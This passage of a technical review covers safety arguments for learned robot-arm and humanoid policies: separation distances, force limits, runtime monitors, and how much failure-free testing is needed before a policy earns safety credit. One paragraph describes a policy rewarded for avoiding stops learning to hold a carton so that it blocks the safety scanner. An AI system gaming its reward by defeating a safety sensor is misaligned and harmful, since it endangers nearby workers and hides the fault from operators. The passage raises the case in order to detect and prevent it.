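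The new controllers cannot yet replace a certified function. In tests on a real arm, the robot was sometimes still moving towards the person after the distance between them had fallen below the minimum, because the person had approached faster than predicted and the arm could not reverse quickly enough. A larger safety margin would make this rarer but would also reduce output.

Better sensors may eventually make moving zones usable in a no-credit argument. Industrial cells usually stop the robot when someone crosses a light curtain, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). If sensors continuously measure the person's position, the robot can keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away, using methods that calculate everywhere the person and the robot could move. Parma and colleagues note that suppliers have begun to sell certified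 systems for tracking people in real time, following a 2022 IEC specification for vision-based protective devices.

### Force limiting at close range

Power and force limiting can avoid some stops. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) reports that a robot in a mock shared task performed best when it combined force limiting with separation monitoring. The robot worked at full speed until a person came within a set distance, then slowed to a force-limited speed instead of stopping.

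*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how planners convert a maximum contact force into a speed limit. With the spring model used earlier for contact forces, the limit is

**v_max = F_max/√(kμ)**

Here F_max is the permitted force, and k and μ are the stiffness and combined mass from that model. Force limiting is better than a complete stop only if the robot can still do useful work at this speed.

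### Costs that come from distrusting the policy

Integrators complained about lost output long before they used learned policies. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of German robot integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. The separation formula applies to those robots whatever program controls them.

The formula also has no term for how often the policy makes mistakes. If an analyst assumed that the picking robot's policy issued only one dangerous command per 1,000 entries, the required distance would stay the same, and the scanner would still stop the arm at every entry. As calculated earlier, using that figure would lower the hazard rate by only 11%, because after the stop failed, the policy would usually still issue a dangerous command before the yearly test.

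Distrust does reduce productivity when it forces the integrator to plan for movements that a known program would never make. For example, suppose an arm can reach 1.3 metres but its task needs only 0.8. With a known path, the integrator might measure the 1.55-metre separation from the edge of the task area, which gives a field with a radius of 2.35 metres. With an untrusted policy, the integrator has to measure from the arm's full reach. The radius is then 2.85 metres and the field covers 47% more floor, so more passers-by trigger stops. A certified position limit at 0.8 metres removes the difference, but the policy can no longer use the rest of the arm's reach.

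Acceleration is a second example. The calculation for 0.75 metres per second assumes that the arm keeps that speed until it starts to brake, but a failed policy could accelerate during the 0.1-second reaction time. If the arm can accelerate as hard as it brakes, it reaches 1.13 metres per second and needs 1.20 metres of separation instead of 0.93. A software fault could also make a hand-written program accelerate, so a strict analyst would include the extra separation for both.

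The Korean motor cell shows how distrusting the policy can affect force limiting. Kim and colleagues calculated a peak impact energy of 0.295 joules in the slow zone, which was below their limits for hands, arms and torso but well above the 0.11 joule limit for the face. They considered contact with the face unlikely because the task kept the arm below 1.2 metres. An analyst who treats the policy as failed cannot rely on this, since the policy might raise the arm. The integrator would need either a certified height limit or a cut in slow-zone speed from 70% to about 43% of normal. The energy figure also came from the robot's recorded movements, so using it without trusting the policy would require a certified speed limit.

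Loads have a similar effect. In the earlier collision example, an arm that might be carrying a 5-kilogram item has to move 14% more slowly than an empty one to keep the peak force the same. An integrator who knows that the arm carries nothing on part of its programmed path could allow the higher speed there.

Kim and colleagues' comparison suggests that fully trusting the policy in their cell would save less than the 9% to 23% of extra production time in the table. A robot that never slowed or stopped for people would have saved at most that much, and a trusted policy would still have to slow down or move aside to avoid hitting anyone.

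If an analyst trusted the policy never to move towards people, the two robot terms would disappear from the separation formula and the distance would fall from 1.55 to 1.10 metres. The remaining 71% comes from the person's walking speed and the allowances for sensing, which are still needed because even a perfect policy could not stop a person from walking into the arm.

### The availability cost of monitoring a network

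A developer who wants to rely on a learned component often adds a monitor that rejects its output when something seems wrong. The monitor also reduces productivity. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures for comparing monitors. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor.

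*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to a network that locates runways in images taken from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft was within its intended operating conditions, another looked for unusual images, and a third examined the network's internal signals. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images.

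| Monitors used | Dangerous images rejected | Dangerous images accepted | Good results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Internal signals only | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The percentages are shares of all images. With all three monitors, the system caught about half the errors but discarded three good results for every error it caught. On moderately blurred images, the monitor for unusual images rejected every image, including the 57.9% the network got right.

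These rates show that replacing the permanently-failed assumption with a monitored network may not increase output. The picking robot's scanner reduces output by 1.7% and stops the arm only when someone is there. A monitor on the network could also stop the arm in an empty cell, whenever the lighting changed or an unfamiliar carton arrived. The rates do not predict how often a robot would stop, because runway images are very different from a robot cell.

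### Separating humanoid robots from workers

Companies are already running industrial pilots with humanoids such as Digit and Apptronik's Apollo, according to Ding and colleagues. Without a certified stop on the robot itself, protection has to come largely from keeping people away.

In their test cell, a Unitree G1 humanoid carries small cubes between two workstations in an area of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor encloses most of the area, and a light curtain guards the one open side. If a person or the robot interrupts the light curtain, the safety controller triggers a stop.

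The cell's detection distance is almost 1.8 metres, so if the open side is 3 metres long, the strip between the curtain and the robot's area covers about 5.3 square metres, more than the 4.5 square metres in which the robot works. If the robot could also walk towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second during the 1.1-second response, the strip would have to be at least 2.3 metres deep.

Most of this loss comes from the robot's need to keep its balance. A humanoid told to stop in mid-step may have to finish the step before it can stand still, so the integrator has to plan for the slowest case. Engineers cannot simply shorten the distance by braking harder, as they might with a fixed arm, because stopping too abruptly could make the humanoid fall. A humanoid with a hand-written task program would need the same strip of floor.

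Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how often the curtain triggers unnecessary stops or how much working time the cell loses. When they deliberately interrupted the radio link, the robot came to a balanced stop within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in every trial. A wireless safety function has to stop the robot when the signal is lost, so the cell loses production time with each lost connection, even if nobody is near.

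### Recovering output without credit

A policy can reduce stops without receiving any credit for safety. If it correctly predicts that a person is coming and moves the robot's work elsewhere, the robot keeps producing. A wrong prediction reduces only output, because the safety function still stops the arm.

How much the policy can reduce the loss depends on the safety function. The picking robot's scanner has a fixed field, so the arm has to stop whenever someone enters, even if the arm is on the far side of the bin. The policy can still affect how often people need to enter. If better grasping prevented half of the entries by reducing jams and dropped items, the loss would fall from 1.7% to 0.8%.

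The policy can also avoid stops that it causes itself. If it exceeds a certified speed limit once a minute and loses five seconds each time, it loses 8% of its working time, several times what it loses when people enter. Training it to stay slightly below the limit would recover nearly all of that time. Fewer stops also mean less wear on the switches and less temptation to bypass the scanner.

A moving zone gives the policy more choice. Suppose the arm from the separation example serves two bins, and a person stands 1 metre from one and 2 metres from the other. The safety function limits the arm to 0.84 metres per second at the nearer bin but allows its full speed of 1.5 at the farther one. A policy that switches bins when someone approaches works at full speed instead of 56% of it. If the policy chooses badly, the certified speed limit still protects the person.

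However, a policy cannot recover output lost to the safety function. If the certified function stops the arm whenever someone is within 2 metres, better predictions do not let the arm work with someone 1 metre away. Adding Kim and colleagues' learned monitor in front of a certified fixed zone would not reduce the 23% to 9%, because the fixed zone would still stop the arm.

For the same reason, Parma and colleagues' increase from 41 to 789 laps does not show how much an uncredited policy could gain. Their controllers replaced the standard speed limit. If a certified function still enforced that limit, a policy could keep only the part of the gain that comes from steering the arm away from the person. Parma and colleagues did not measure that part separately.

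Bajrami and colleagues' camera system is better evidence that learning can recover output without credit in the safety argument. It only recommends a field size, which a safety engineer reviews before anyone changes the scanner. A camera error could lead to a poor recommendation but could not disable the scanner or change its settings. The two companies required this separation before allowing the system into working cells.

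Even so, Bajrami and colleagues found no other companies willing to test the system. One reason was that changing an accepted safety design requires a new risk assessment. An update that teaches an uncredited policy to avoid stops may not require one, as long as the robot, its tools and its tasks stay the same.

If training rewards a policy only for avoiding stops, the policy may learn to hold a carton between the scanner and the aisle, so that the scanner detects fewer people. The safety argument covers this behaviour only if the safety function works in every position the policy can create. Developers can make the behaviour less likely by rewarding completed work rather than few stops. The operator can also count entries with a separate camera. If as many people enter as before but the scanner triggers fewer stops, the operator should shut down the cell and check what is blocking the scanner's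 view.

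## What evidence would justify giving the policy credit?

The alternative to treating the learned policy as permanently failed is to measure how often it issues dangerous commands and count a low rate as risk reduction. IEC 61508 allows this for an uncertified controller, provided the claimed rate is no lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Giving credit is reasonable because a policy that has worked for years without a dangerous command is safer than one that issues them constantly, and the permanently-failed assumption treats the two the same. Credit can also apply to hazards that the protective stop does not cover, such as thrown items. But it is hard to collect enough evidence and keep it valid.

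### How much failure-free operation a claim needs

Suppose developers want to claim that the policy issues at most r dangerous commands per hour, and they run it for T hours without seeing one.

1. If the true rate were r and dangerous commands arrived at random, the probability of seeing none in T hours would be e^(−rT).
2. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%, so rT must be at least ln 20, or about 3.
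3. The length of the test follows:

**T ≈ 3/r**

A claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour needs about 300,000 hours, or 50 years of the picking robot's operation. The same rule applies to claims per entry. The table counts clean entries, in which the policy issues no dangerous command.

| Claimed rate of dangerous commands | Clean entries needed | Time in one cell | Time in 100 cells | Reduction in calculated hazard rate |
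|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 entries | 3,000 | 4 months | 1 day | 11% |
| One per 10,000 entries | 30,000 | 3.3 years | 12 days | 2.9-fold |
| One per 100,000 entries | 300,000 | 33 years | 4 months | 23-fold |
| One per 150,000 entries (10⁻⁵ per hour) | 450,000 | 50 years | 6 months | 34-fold |

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were higher than claimed, a test of this length would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no failures (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is not the probability that the policy meets the claim.

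A policy that only just meets the claim will almost certainly fail the test. To have a 90% chance of completing 300,000 entries without a dangerous command, a policy needs a true rate of about one per 2.8 million entries, 28 times lower than the claimed rate. A single dangerous command raises the requirement from 300,000 entries to about 474,000, or 53 years in one cell. If the developers retrain the policy in response, the retrained policy is a new one and needs its own test.

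Robotics researchers usually run far shorter tests, because they want to compare policies, not support safety claims. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes one team's protocol of 50 hardware trials for each task, policy and test condition. According to *Physical AI*, 50 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 5.8%, which is 5,800 times the rate of one in 100,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a 5% failure rate, but at 90% confidence.

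### When a fleet can shorten the test

A thousand picking cells would produce 300,000 entries in 12 days. Developers can combine the cells' results only if every cell runs the same version of the policy, the cells represent the places where the claim will apply, and someone reliably recognises dangerous commands.

An average across sites can hide a bad one. If all the dangerous commands came from one cell in 1,000, a fleet average of one dangerous command per 100,000 entries would mean one per 100 entries in that cell, or 90 a year. A 12-day test would also miss seasonal changes in light and most of the wear on cameras and grippers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that the number of objects matters more than the number of trials for claims about new products. Three million clean picks of 200 products give only 200 samples of how the policy handles a product, which supports a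 claim that at most about 1.5% of similar products cause trouble.

The 3/r rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but a cell may run for months under easy conditions that produce no failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when an assessor allows for correlation between trials, more failure-free testing can eventually reduce confidence in the system. A very long clean run may suggest that the test conditions hardly vary.

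The claim weakens in proportion to the share of dangerous commands that reviewers miss. If they miss half, 300,000 apparently clean entries support a rate of one per 50,000 instead of one per 100,000.

The protective stop makes this recognition harder. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after a vehicle brakes does not show whether braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model used. At the picking cell, the scanner stops the arm at every entry, so nobody sees what the arm would have done next. Engineers could keep recording the policy's commands after the stop, but the policy would then receive images of a stationary arm and might behave differently.

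A fenced test cell avoids this problem. Testers can switch off the stop and move a mannequin into the robot's reach once a minute. Ten cells running day and night could complete 300,000 entries in three weeks. The result would apply to entries by people only if the policy reacts to the mannequin as it does to people.

The records also need to distinguish kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad analysed a vehicle safety monitor that fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the log shows whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, their most cautious usable analysis requires about 10¹³ further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. If the log shows only that a failure occurred, the requirement appears about 1,000 times smaller, which is too optimistic. A robot's log should likewise record blows, crushing and thrown items separately.

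Developers can install the first robot before they finish all the testing. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a staged approach for aircraft, in which flight tests have to support confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. Safe operation in those months then supports a claim about the next six months of a larger fleet. Robot developers could start with an argument that gives the policy no credit, rely on the safety functions to protect people while they collect evidence from the robot cells, and claim credit later. This does not work for hazards that the safety functions don't cover, because nothing would protect people in the meantime.

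### Why retraining can void the evidence

The 3/r rule assumes a constant rate of dangerous commands. Zhao and colleagues use a constant rate for a finalised version of a vehicle in unchanging conditions, and they treat thorough retraining of a component as a change that may alter the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their results to the period between significant updates, such as further training.

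Retraining can make a policy worse even when its developers expect an improvement. In Terrosi and colleagues' driving experiment, the controller crashed more often after the third stage of training than after the second.

Frequent updates leave little time to collect evidence. If developers retrained the picking policy every month, each cell would contribute about 750 entries per version. Even 400 cells would need the whole month to support a claim of one dangerous command per 100,000 entries, and by then the next version would be due.

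Discarding all the old evidence may be too strict. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the common practice of reusing either all of it or none. They calculate how much a vehicle's winter record can support a claim about summer, if the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

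In that example, the driving conditions change but the vehicle stays the same. Weather and traffic records can support the belief that summer conditions are no worse, but developers have no comparable records showing that a retrained network is no worse than the old one. The paper leaves changes to the system itself for future work.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include a template for updates in their safety arguments for systems with learned components. It requires developers to show that a change is adequate, that they have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that their update process can handle it. If the policy has credit, showing that a change is adequate would include new evidence about dangerous commands.

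### What prior knowledge adds

Bayesian methods can shorten the test by combining its results with what an assessor already believes. Zhao and colleagues use a conservative version, in which the assessor states only beliefs that evidence can support and assumes the worst about everything else.

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the policy's true rate is at most ε per entry, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most p, where p is larger than ε. The most pessimistic belief that fits puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. After n clean entries, the odds in favour of the lower rate are θe^(−εn) to (1 − θ)e^(−pn). The test can end when those odds reach 19 to 1, which happens at

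**n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]/(p − ε)**

For a claim of one dangerous command per 100,000 entries and an ε of one per million, the formula gives:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most one per million | Clean entries needed | Time in one cell |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 | 36 years |
| 80% | 173,000 | 19 years |
| 90% | 83,000 | 9 years |
| 95% | 0 | none |

As the last row shows, an assessor who is confident enough beforehand needs no test. For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this initial confidence largely on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The picking robot's analyst cannot do the same when claiming credit for the policy, because the argument already counts the protective stop separately.

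Evidence about the network itself is weaker. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that a practical neural network can ever be nearly perfect, because researchers find failures in such networks so easily. Before testing, an assessor would therefore have trouble justifying even 80% confidence that the network issues no more than one dangerous command per million entries.

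### A worked reliability assessment

Another way to use test results efficiently is to weight them by an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, applied this to networks that classify inputs. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and calculate

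**λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ**

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in region i, λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that region, and λ is the overall probability of an error.

In their simplest example, each input is a point in a square, and the network has to classify it. They divided the square into 62,500 regions, used data to estimate how often inputs fall in each one, and tested the network on random points in each. The average error over all regions was 0.30%. Weighting the regions by these frequencies raised the average to 0.49%, because the boundary between the classes, where most errors happen, ran through the part of the square where inputs were most common. The upper limit at 97.5% confidence was also 0.49% after rounding.

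That narrow margin covers only sampling uncertainty. It depends on assumptions that may fail in practice, such as that the data represent real use. Camera images have far too many regions to test, so the researchers compressed the images and sampled a limited number of regions. They tried this on a simulated underwater robot that recognises objects such as pipes and gas canisters, and on a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs.

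An error rate of 0.49% is about one in 200 inputs, roughly 500 times a claimed rate of one per 100,000. The two figures also measure different things. A misclassified image may be harmless, while a robot policy can produce a dangerous movement from a series of commands that each look reasonable. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for complete robot policies at the error rates a safety argument would need.

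The weighting would still help the picking robot's developers plan their tests. If someone crouches beside the bin in one of every 1,000 entries, a test of 3,000 ordinary entries will include only about three such cases. Testing crouching separately gives a much better estimate of its error rate. If crouching later becomes more common, the developers can change its weight without repeating the tests. They would have to repeat them after retraining the policy, because retraining can change the error rate in every situation.

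### Monitors that predict failure

A monitor that detects when the policy is about to fail could in principle reduce the rate of dangerous commands that reach the motors. Bensalem and colleagues recommend seeking guarantees for a network and its monitor together. They also note that a monitor rejecting every input makes the network safe but useless.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on such alarms helps. They ran two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, through 1,562 simulated episodes, 262 of which failed. They then restored the simulation to earlier moments and compared letting the policy continue with having it first carry out a fixed recovery movement. They separately calculated what would be lost by stopping and starting again.

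One monitor raised an alarm when the gripper had made little progress for some time. The table shows its results on the harder set of tasks.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average time of alarm, out of 220 steps | 133 | 129 |
| False alarms in successful episodes | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| False alarms at which resetting breaks even | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Break-even for a perfect, immediate detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |

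With either policy, resetting the robot at every alarm took more time than ignoring the monitor. This comparison counts only delays, and a factory might accept more false alarms to prevent an injury. Late alarms are more relevant to safety. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures on these tasks, only 14 included a moment from which the policy was likely enough to succeed by continuing. Adding the recovery movement raised this to 34. Among failures that could have been avoided by continuing, each monitor raised its alarm too late more than half the time.

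The study also shows how easily a monitor can look better than it is. All 262 failed episodes ran out of time, so they were always the longest. A score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restricted the progress monitor to the early part of each episode, its score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

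*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) used the same scale to compare signals from three policies' motor commands over 450 simulated episodes. Frequent reversals of direction predicted failure well, scoring 0.79 to 0.93, while violations of a speed limit scored only 0.41 to 0.69. One policy failed 38% of its attempts with movements that looked physically normal. Gupta calculated the reversal rate over whole episodes, so the result does not show that reversals can give a warning in time.

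Both studies predict task failure, but a policy can fail without causing harm, and it can also complete a task dangerously. To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor stops at least 99% of dangerous commands, developers would need to show that it stopped all of about 300 such commands. A good policy rarely produces that many, and artificial ones may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. If developers credit the monitor with preventing harm, it also becomes a safety function and needs the same certification as the scanner.

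### No credit for any hazard

Giving the policy no credit is the best choice when the safety functions cover every serious hazard, because the safety argument then needs no test of the policy and still holds after the policy is retrained. For the picking robot, the more reliable stop discussed earlier would lower the hazard rate about as much as giving the policy credit would, and justifying that credit would take 33 years of clean operation in one cell.

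Treating the policy as permanently failed suits fixed arms that handle a restricted range of objects, especially when the developer updates the policy often or has only a few cells. It suits a robot that handles knives or hot castings only if guards or other measures deal with those hazards.

### Capped credit

A safety standard or company rule could allow credit for the policy but cap it. IEC 61511 does this for an uncertified controller in a process plant, with a tenfold cap. The cap limits how far a mistaken claim can distort the calculated hazard rate. If an analyst assumes that the policy issues a dangerous command at one entry in ten, and it actually issues one at every entry, the true hazard rate is at most ten times the calculated one.

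With such a cap, credit barely lowers a busy cell's hazard rate from random failures of the stop. Assuming that the policy issues a dangerous command at one entry in ten would lower the picking robot's hazard rate by only 0.1%. To lower the rate tenfold, the developers would have to claim one dangerous command per 42,000 entries, and supporting that claim would take 14 years of clean operation in one cell.

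The result is different in an automated warehouse cell that people enter once a year. If the stop is also tested yearly, a policy that issues a tenth as many dangerous commands would reduce the hazard rate 7.6-fold, and about 30 clean entries would support the claim of a tenfold reduction in commands. The developers could stage those entries in a few hours, provided the staged entries represent real ones. Capped credit therefore suits rarely entered cells with stable policies. Machinery standards offer only a partial equivalent, such as the one-level reduction in ISO 13849-1.

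Modest credit for the policy also helps against design faults in the stop, because a tenfold credit lowers Littlewood and Rushby's bound on joint failure by the same factor. But the assessor's doubts about the policy and the stop may be linked. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2017 that seeing a complex system fail may suggest that the problem is difficult, and so reduce confidence in the simple backup too.

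### Credit only for uncovered hazards

Evidence about the policy is most useful where no safety function can prevent the harm. If the picking robot throws items half as often, it hits people with them half as often, but halving the dangerous commands that the stop covers barely changes the risk of injury.

If the robot handles light cartons and the company will accept one person being hit every ten years in each cell, the policy may throw an item during no more than one in 90,000 entries into the cell. Supporting the claim that it meets this limit takes 30 years of operation without such a throw in one cell, or less than four months in 100 cells. The tests have to take place where a thrown carton cannot hit anyone.

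Developers could collect trials faster by counting every pick in an empty cell as a trial, at one pick per entry. At 500 picks an hour, one cell would finish the trials in 540 hours. But the policy may behave differently when people are near, for instance if a worker's hand covers the wrist camera.

For steel castings, the company might accept only one hit every 10,000 years in each cell. The test would then take 30,000 cell-years, or 30 years with 1,000 cells. The claimed rate would also be far below the lowest that IEC 61508 allows for an uncertified controller, so the cell needs a screen that can stop a casting.

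Giving the policy credit for hazards that no other safeguard covers suits robots that handle varied but fairly harmless objects, such as parcels, laundry or packaged food, where guards would get in the way and a mistake would cause at most a minor injury. After each retraining, the developers would have to repeat the tests for throwing and dropping, but the part of the safety argument that relies on the protective stop would remain valid.
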